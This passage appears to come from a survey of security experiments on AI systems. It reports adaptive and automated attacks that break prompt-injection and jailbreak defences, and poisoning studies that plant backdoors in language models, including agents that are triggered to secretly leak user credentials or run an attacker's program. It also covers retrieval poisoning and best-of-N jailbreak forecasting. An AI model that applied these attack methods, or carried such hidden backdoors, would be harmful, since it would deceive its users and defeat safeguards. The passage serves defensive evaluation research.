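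MELON runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from a document rather than the user. Search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

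Much of the study used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office tasks with tools such as email and a calendar, while reading text that an attacker may have altered. These are the results for two of the four models, in per cent:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
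| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A designer who tested any of these defences on that model with that attack could have reported an attack success rate of 0%, but the defence would have contributed nothing to that result.

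GPT-5 Mini was also harder to attack by search, and Spotlighting, which marks trusted text, seemed to help protect it. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise attack success rates on this model too. PIGuard was the hardest defence to break on Gemini, but the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence.

The study left out defences that make an assistant plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Most of the study's attacks can't work against such a defence, because the text arrives too late to change the plan. But an assistant often needs to read that text before it can decide what to do, so these defences suit only some tasks.

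### People against automated search

The search program and people in the competition attacked the same assistants, some defended and some not, in 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in every one. Participants weren't told whether there was a defence, but they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions and adjust their next attempt.

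This doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search program. The program had one run per scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each one. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse. Nasr and colleagues think the program would do considerably better with several independent runs, since its results varied a lot between runs.

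The human results also look very different when counted by attempts. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. In another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was added. The detector probably didn't make the assistant easier to attack. The prizes rewarded short texts, so people had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked, and skill varied widely. The percentages therefore depend on the participants' behaviour and skill as well as on the defence.

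### Automating the attacker

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can break defences unaided, which would give every designer a skilled attacker at little cost. The benchmark contains 75 defences for image classifiers, of which 51 are real research code and 24 are tidy versions written as exercises for students. The AI receives the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed limit to fool the defence. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

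In the first version, from March 2025, the best system on real code was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11 with a multi-step attack. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the AI never found a way round them. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Surviving this test is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A successful attack isn't conclusive either, because the benchmark sometimes uses simplified versions of the original defences.

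The latest published scores come from the final version of July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025):

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two models were almost equally good at the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

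In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had AI agents invent new attack methods instead of breaking one defence at a time. They gave the agents a library of more than 30 published methods and a program for scoring new ones, then let them work without human help. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. With the same amount of computation, the best published method got 48% of dangerous test requests past the model, and the best new method got 80% past it. On a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, prompt injections by the best earlier method worked 82% of the time after tuning, and those by the best new method worked 100% of the time.

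The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning existing ideas, and did much worse when they started with only one earlier method. Panfilov and colleagues argue that new defences should at least be tested with this kind of automated research. The test suits some defences better than others, because the agents had full access to the models they attacked and the researchers had already chosen what number to minimise. Tramèr and colleagues call that choice the key component of any adaptive attack.

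### Adaptation and effort

These studies refute many particular claims, and they suggest that attacks succeed more often when the attacker adapts to the defence and puts in more effort. It is harder to say how much each contributes, because the attack method, the attacker's knowledge and the number of attempts usually all changed between the original test and the new one.

A few comparisons isolate fairly well how much an attacker gains by taking a defence into account, and the gain varies with the defence. Grosse and colleagues' detector caught Carlini and Wagner's attack 98.5% of the time, but the same attack succeeded every time once it took the detector into account. Knowledge of the MELON defence raised the success rate of search from 76% to 95%.

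Other results suggest that attacks succeed because of the effort put into them. Search raised the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 100% when the model had no defence. The program could therefore adapt only to the model, which it did by learning from its responses over many attempts. Similarly, the *Claudini* agents developed their attack on MetaSecAlign using other models and an unrelated task, so it succeeded because they had found a better search method, not because they had studied the defence.

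Attacks described as "adaptive" can differ greatly in strength. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested newer models with attacks written by hand for each scenario. These succeeded only 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% on GPT-5.1, and the paper concludes that attacks now lag behind defences. But Nasr and colleagues' search had succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini. The studies used different tasks, so the gap may have several causes, but a handful of handwritten attacks is clearly a much weaker test than hundreds of queries with feedback.

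Adaptive attackers don't always win. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models attacked each other's agents for up to 15 rounds and succeeded in 108 of 945 contests, or 11.4%. Success rates varied widely by model and scenario. In a larger follow-up on two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to protect a secret in 30 of 60 contests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 3. When the attacker appealed to an invented authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. An attacker who can choose the scenario will do much better than the average suggests.

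Designers still choose most of the attacks on their own defences. *APEX* (2026) describes a defence for agents and reports that adaptive attacks against it had a 0% success rate on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, its designers also tried an automated attack, but it did hardly better than the original attacks and put so little pressure on the defence that they left it out of their adaptive tests. They disclosed this and said that stronger attacks would be needed there. The 0% could mean that the defence is very good or that the attacks were poor, and an independent team with a strong incentive to break the defence would be better placed to find out.

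The 2018 study covered every defence of a certain kind at one conference, so seven broken out of nine is a reasonable estimate of how common the problem was there. Tramèr and colleagues, and later Nasr and colleagues, picked defences to represent a range of ideas, so their results of thirteen out of thirteen and twelve out of twelve are not failure rates for all published defences.

The success rates also don't show which of the twelve defences is best, because Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and mostly kept the benchmark its designers had used. The 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers is for jailbreaks by reinforcement learning, and the 71% against PIGuard is for prompt injections by search, so the difference doesn't measure the two defences' relative strength.

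### The case for imperfect filters

A filter that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited", because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the static attack's success rate from 30% to zero. When the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries it needed rose from 13 to 46. Each extra query gives the operator another chance to notice the attack and block the attacker's account, though this doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a private copy.

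Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the defence disrupts honest users' work. The assistant completed almost 50% fewer tasks with PIGuard, a loss few companies would accept. It completed almost as many tasks with PromptGuard as without it, but PromptGuard lowered the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 26%.

Adding more filters helps less than it might seem, because an attacker can look for text that gets past all of them at once. If two filters each let 71% of attacks through and their mistakes were independent, only about 50% would pass both, but an attacker who targets both together can exceed that. Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier and its detector together, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several detectors combined. A second layer of a different kind, such as requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends an email, doesn't depend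 on recognising the attack.

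## Experiments on poisoned training data and backdoors

In the renewed attacks on published defences, several factors usually changed at once. Poisoning is easier to study one factor at a time, because researchers can train the same model repeatedly and change only the number of poisoned examples or the amount of clean data around them. The obstacle is compute, since each measurement requires another training run.

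### 250 documents at every size

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so on that assumption an attacker needs more poisoned documents to attack a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size they tested.

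The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

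The measure of success was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model has to choose from at each step. Gibberish has a very high perplexity, and an increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training text this was, and how many such documents would make up 0.1%:

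| Model's parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

An attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned documents has no extra work when the model is larger, whereas one who needed a fixed percentage would have to write 22 times as many for the largest model as for the smallest. A larger dataset also has more places to plant the documents.

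In the table, larger models were also trained on more text, so two effects might have cancelled out. More clean text could dilute the poison, while larger models, which learn from fewer examples, could pick it up more easily. The runs with half and double the usual text help to separate these effects. At a fixed model size, this fourfold change in clean text made little difference. The 2-billion-parameter model on half its usual text and the 600-million-parameter model on double its usual text were also trained on similar amounts of text (20 and 24 billion tokens), and 250 poisoned documents worked on both.

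### Density, order and learning rate

To test other factors with less compute, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on partly poisoned text. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

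The number of poisoned examples needed was not perfectly constant. At each training step, a model processes a batch of examples and adjusts its parameters once. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, but they didn't test this directly.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, gave similar results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the language switch with a success rate above 80% from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples:

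$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, a dataset 100 times as large requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same attack success rate. Other formulas might fit the data about as well, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula.

The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, mattered much more. With 1,000 total examples, raising it sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The order of the examples also mattered. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, poisoned examples at the start of training mostly failed because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poisoned examples at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them, but not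 if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then.

Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Training on about 100 examples of German questions answered in English reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. These examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, though, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not think to include them.

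### Replies and replications in 2026

The result soon became a standard reference. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, calls the attack's dependence on the absolute number of poisoned documents a key finding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against generalising too far from it. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, and they were much smaller than frontier models, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

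Two later studies suggest that they do. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to act as an agent with a backdoor. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the agent added a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning this in its reply. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and independently varied the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, and success became common only from about 1,000 upwards. The poisoned share didn't predict which runs succeeded.

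The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful backdoors trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 activated on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same numbers of examples but different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

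The number of poisoned examples an attack needs in fine-tuning depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn and how the training works. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name. They counted the attack as successful on a test request if at least one of 32 responses contained the malicious command.

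With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% at every size tested. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, it was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so this comparison isolates model size fairly well. But the 1.7-billion model's results ranged from 24% to 84% across three seeds, and the tests with 250 documents used one seed each.

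The 250 documents may have failed for several reasons. The behaviour was more complex than gibberish and had to survive three further stages of clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining. The documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only an eighth as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues used. Length can't be the whole explanation, because 2,500 documents contained slightly more poisoned text than that experiment and still gave a success rate of only 1.4% on the largest model, although that test used a different trigger. The style of the documents also made a large difference. At the same 0.1% share, the success rate on the largest model was 3.2% with another style, instead of 92.7%.

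For other kinds of harm, there may be no threshold. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a model preferred one of two named entities after training on planted public discussions. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. After later instruction tuning, larger models retained less than 15% of the effect, while the smallest retained about 40%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, so we can't assume that larger models are always more vulnerable.

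Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage instead of a planted behaviour. They trained models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. It roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share is what matters. This needn't contradict the near-constant count for backdoors. A rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so more clean text does little to correct what the model learned about it, but a model's general quality depends on everything it reads.

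### How researchers test backdoor defences

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2018 and 2025. It also reports the results of more than 3,000 new experiments.

About 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker (67% of those at security conferences and 55% of those at AI conferences). Over 73% were tested on MNIST's handwritten digits or on CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger. Just 9 of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. This matters because an attack may be invisible in the image but obvious in the model's internal representation of it, or the reverse, and a defence that inspects only one may miss it.

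The two most common test attacks, BadNets and Blended, both date from 2017. About 80% of the papers released code, but only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

For their experiments, Abad and colleagues chose 16 defences with public code, covering most of the stages and types in the classification of backdoor defences described earlier. (Some passages of the paper count 15.) They varied four other factors:

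- Dataset: MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet.
- Architecture: three convolutional networks, which build up an image from local patterns, and one vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start.
- Attack: five kinds, with triggers ranging from a visible patch to subtle changes. One of them, Narcissus, is a clean-label attack.
- Poisoning rate: 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the training images, as well as none.

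The successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing time. They covered known attacks on image classifiers but not the cryptographic backdoors that no efficient test can find.

### Attack success and clean accuracy

In backdoor research, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A defence can lower it by removing the backdoor or by ruining the model. An ImageNet classifier so damaged that it guesses at random among 1,000 classes has an ASR of only 0.1%. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary images that the model still classifies correctly, therefore needs checking too.

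On ImageNet, only Metasift, which works on the dataset before training begins, did well on both ASR and clean accuracy. It kept the ASR at or below 1% and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80% on all four architectures. The other defences left the backdoor working, failed to finish, or reduced clean accuracy almost to zero, in which case the ASR alone could have made a ruined model look well defended.

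The results on CIFAR-100 were quite different. These are averages over attacks and architectures, in per cent:

| Defence | ASR, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poisoned | ASR, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.0 | 3.5 | 23.1 | 3.1 |
| BadExpert | 66.8 | 81.0 | 98.7 | 80.1 |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 12.6 | 68.3 | 9.1 |
| NAD | 32.0 | 65.1 | 25.0 | 62.1 |
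| PDB | 34.3 | 64.6 | 20.7 | 60.5 |

AIBD has a perfect ASR at the lower poisoning rate but makes the classifier useless. BadExpert has the best accuracy but hardly stops the attack. NAD and PDB offer the best compromise here, though on ImageNet NAD ruined accuracy and PDB failed. Metasift, the only defence that succeeded on ImageNet, was one of the worst on CIFAR-100.

It seems odd that NAD and PDB did better against more poison. Heavier poisoning may be easier to find and undo, but the attacks included in the average also changed. Narcissus poisons images of a single class, which make up only 1% of CIFAR-100, so it can't be included in the averages at 5% or 20%. It was also one of the hardest attacks to stop. NAD and PDB reduced the ASR of simpler triggers to 1% or less on this dataset, but Narcissus could get past defences that inspect pixels or parameters. The table therefore doesn't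 isolate the effect of the poisoning rate on either defence.

The defences' results also depended on the model's architecture. Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-100 to about 7% on one convolutional network, but only to 51% on the vision transformer. When Abad and colleagues ran one setup ten times for each defence, the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, so a small difference between two defences in a single run is weak evidence that one is better.

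Because the experiments cover many combinations, they show that dataset, architecture and trigger can each change which defence looks best, but they are less informative about why. ImageNet has more images, more classes and larger images than CIFAR-100, so changing the dataset changes all three at once. Abad and colleagues also used every defence with its default settings, which treats all defences alike but probably underestimates some of them. A poor result on ImageNet may reflect settings chosen for smaller images. Some methods failed only because they didn't finish in ten hours, and they may work with more computing power.

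### Dose and refusals in a retrieval system

Another way to measure the effect of poison is to plan the doses and the combinations of defences in advance. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) does this for a chatbot that answers questions about UK building regulations. The chatbot searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. The attacker poisons this collection but not the model's training data, so each test requires a new index of documents instead of a new model.

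The experiment had 150 questions, such as how wide an escape stair must be, and added one, three or five false passages for each targeted question. Each larger set of passages included the smaller ones, and the attack, corpus and settings stayed the same. An attack succeeded only if the answer gave the false value, left out the correct one and wasn't a refusal. Across all questions, the attack success rate rose from 13% with one passage to 16% with three and 24% with five.

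The rise came from a larger share of false evidence, as false passages went from about 22% of the references in an answer to about 42%. It didn't come from better retrieval, because answers already cited the false passage every time at the lowest dose.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that PoisonedRAG, the attack this one follows, had an ASR above 90% in earlier tests that also used five poisoned documents per question. Those tests used different documents and models, and perhaps a less strict definition of success, so the gap in ASR can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

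He's thesis then tested three layers of defence against a second attack, aimed at the graph of entities and relations that the system builds from its documents. One layer ranks passages partly by whether they come from an approved list of documents. Another compares numbers in the graph with official values. The last checks each sentence of the answer against its cited source and withholds the answer if it can't confirm the sentence. With each layer either on or off, there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations, and testing all of them is called a full factorial design. The graph layer made no measurable difference, so four combinations show the main results, in per cent:

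| Layers switched on | ASR | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Source filter | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
| Answer check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Both | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |

Using both layers gives the lowest ASR, but the system then refuses most questions and gives fewer correct answers to poisoned questions than it did with no defence. A refusal counts as a failed attack, just as a correct answer does, so a defence can reach a low ASR by answering almost nothing. The thesis also reports accuracy on only the questions that the system answered. That measure leaves out refusals, so the combination looks strong again, at 84%.

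The factorial design also shows that the layers' effects can't simply be added. The source filter raised the share of correct answers to poisoned questions by 43.5 points on its own, but only by 14.8 points with the answer check on. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

$$(19.4 - 4.6) - (85.6 - 42.1) = -28.7$$

The answer check withheld many answers that the filter had made correct. Testing each layer separately would have missed this.

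The source filter did well because none of the false documents were on the approved list, so it could exclude their passages without recognising that they were false. To test whether the filter would also exclude genuine new documents, He added a real amendment to the regulations but left it off the list. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 16 when it was on the list and 3 when it was absent. The filter had blocked passages from the amendment, but the amendment's content reached the model through descriptions in the graph, which none of the three layers inspects. A closer look at two of the attacks that had succeeded despite the filter showed that the false claims had taken the same route.

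## Experiments on attacks at the time of use

Studying attacks on a finished model takes less compute than studying poisoning, because researchers can change the attack without retraining the model. They can allow larger changes to the input, more attempts or a better search, and see whether the attack succeeds more often. It is harder to find out which properties of the model matter, since two models that differ in size have usually also been trained differently.

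### One budget, three searches

Hou and Liu's experiments on CIFAR-10 varied the size of the change and the strength of the search separately. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that researchers run together. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 after ordinary training and after adversarial training at 8/255, in per cent:

| Training | Attack | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
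|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FGSM | 95.09 | 62.42 | 47.46 | 34.76 | 21.11 |
| Ordinary | PGD | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary | AutoAttack | 95.09 | 27.78 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | FGSM | 84.07 | 80.33 | 76.25 | 67.89 | 52.39 |
| Adversarial | PGD | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack | 84.07 | 74.32 | 68.10 | 56.97 | 31.29 |

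At 2/255, AutoAttack cuts the ordinary network's accuracy to 2%, while FGSM leaves it with half its original accuracy, so testing with FGSM alone would make the network seem more robust than it is. A better search can even matter more than a larger budget, since AutoAttack at 1/255 does more damage to this network than FGSM at 4/255.

The effect of the search depends on the budget. On the ordinary network, PGD and AutoAttack are 30 points apart at 1/255, but both reduce accuracy to zero at 8/255, so comparing attacks requires a budget at which neither succeeds every time. On the adversarially trained network, the gap between them grows with the budget, from 6 points at 1/255 to 12 at 8/255.

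The search can also change which defence looks better. Hou and Liu designed a network that takes the perturbation budget as an extra input and trains on several budgets at once. At 8/255 it beat ordinary adversarial training under PGD, with 45.16% accuracy against 43.10%, but did worse under AutoAttack, with 25.28% against 31.29%. On a larger network, their design was slightly ahead under PGD and 13 points behind under AutoAttack. Hou and Liu write that it matches or beats the alternatives under all three attacks, but their AutoAttack figures contradict this. They also gave the network the attacker's true budget, which a real defender wouldn't know. With the budget input fixed at 8/255, accuracy on clean images fell from 93.85% to 87.44%.

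Budgets are harder to interpret for text. Hou and Liu attacked a classifier of news articles by replacing words, with a limit on how different each replacement could be from the original. As they relaxed the limit from 0.1 to 0.9, the accuracy of a classifier with ordinary training fell from 82.0% to 7.9%. But a very different word may change what the article is about, in which case the classifier's new answer may be correct.

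### Why attacks transfer

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) studied the transfer of attacks when the attacker can't query the target and so has to train a substitute model on similar data from elsewhere.

Their analysis assumes that the change is small enough for the target's loss to rise in a nearly straight line. Suppose the attacker moves an input by a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the substitute's loss fastest. The target's loss then rises by about

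$$\epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\phi$$

where $\|g\|$ is the length of the target's own gradient and $\phi$ is the angle between the two models' gradients.

The length of the gradient measures how vulnerable the target is. If it is short, small changes do little harm, even when the attacker has full knowledge. The cosine measures how well the two models' gradients align, and is 1 if they point the same way. If it is 0.3, the transfer attack raises the loss 30% as much as a white-box attack of the same size. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which also helps explain why random noise is so ineffective.

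The third factor is the complexity of the substitute. A complex model's loss tends to have many small peaks that depend on chance features of its training data. An attack may climb one of these peaks and stop at an input that fools the substitute but not the target. That input may fail even against a model of the same type trained on different data. A simpler substitute has a smoother loss, so an attack is more likely to find a weakness that other models share.

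Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces. They used several types of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks, and varied the complexity of each through its settings. The experiments supported all three factors, both for evasion and for poisoning that makes a classifier useless. Simpler models usually made better substitutes, and targets with smaller gradients, which regularisation can produce, were harder to attack.

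The choice of substitute can greatly affect how well an attack works. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted attacks built on an ordinary substitute much better than attacks built on an adversarially trained one. Because the target was the same in both cases, its vulnerability can't explain the difference. The adversarially trained substitute's gradients were probably better aligned with the target's, and the smoothness of its loss may also have helped the attacks.

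Attacks on language models can transfer too. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used GCG to find strings that jailbroke one model, then tried them on another, Qwen3 8B. The strings succeeded on 15% of requests. The paper describes the first model as an 8-billion-parameter model in one place and as a 0.5-billion-parameter model from a different family in another, so we can't tell how similar it was to Qwen3 8B.

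### Forecasting many attempts

The formula for repeated attempts forecasts poorly if it uses the same success probability for every request, because some forbidden requests succeed almost immediately and others fail hundreds of times. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate this variation in success probability from a small number of attempts and use it to predict the attack success rate (ASR) after many more.

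1. Try each request $n$ times, for example 100, and count the successes.
2. Fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the requests' success probabilities. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding.
3. Calculate how many requests will still have failed every time after $N$ attempts:

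$$1-\text{ASR}_N \approx (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose that 20% of requests have failed 100 times. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, about 6% will still have failed after 1,000 attempts, and an ASR of 95% will take 1,600. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, about 13% will still have failed after 1,000, and an ASR of 95% will take roughly 100,000. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ makes success rates rise faster, but their formula implies the opposite.)

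The fitted curve allows for requests that succeed rarely and have not succeeded so far. A request that succeeds one time in 500 will probably fail all of its first 100 attempts, but it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Applying the repeated-attempts formula to each request's observed success rate would be simpler, but it would give that request a probability of zero after 100 failures.

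Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points over the twelve combinations, compared with 12.04 for the simpler forecast. (Their introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.) The largest error was 6 points, when they predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The method still worked fairly well with only 40 requests, with an average error of 2.9 points.

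They also used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts an attacker would need to reach an ASR of 95%. In three cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The third prediction required hardly any forecasting, since they had already made 200 attempts.

The best attack for one attempt may not be the best for many. A language model trained to write jailbreaks initially did better against GPT-4.1-mini than random changes to the letters of a request. The random changes were ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had an attack success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained attacker. The trained attacker's successes were concentrated on fewer requests, so extra attempts helped it less.

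These forecasts apply to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. They also assume that attempts are independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer attempts. The method predicts the success rate measured by the judge, which may be much higher than the true rate after 1,000 attempts because each attempt is another chance for a false positive.

### Model size and training

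Ehghaghi and colleagues compared how much computation an attacker needs to jailbreak models of different sizes. They tested GCG, ready-made jailbreak templates, and PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request after each failure. Counting computation instead of attempts matters because one step of GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times, while trying a template runs it once. Each attack had up to ten steps on each of 200 requests.

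The results below give the average computation per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, at which half of the requests had succeeded for three versions of Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | GCG, cost | GCG, final ASR | PAIR, cost | PAIR, final ASR | Templates, cost | Templates, final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 33.9 | 97% | 13.4 | 98% |
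| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 38.9 | 97% | 22.8 | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the computation required rose by a factor of 20 for GCG but only 2.8 for templates. Part of this increase arises because the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 14 times as much computation even if the model is no harder to fool. The final ASRs, which leave out this effect, show that the larger models resisted GCG somewhat better but did little better against the two attacks that require less computation. GCG also ran for only ten steps, far fewer than the 500 it had in the comparison with Generation Exploitation, so it might have succeeded against the larger models if it had run a little longer.

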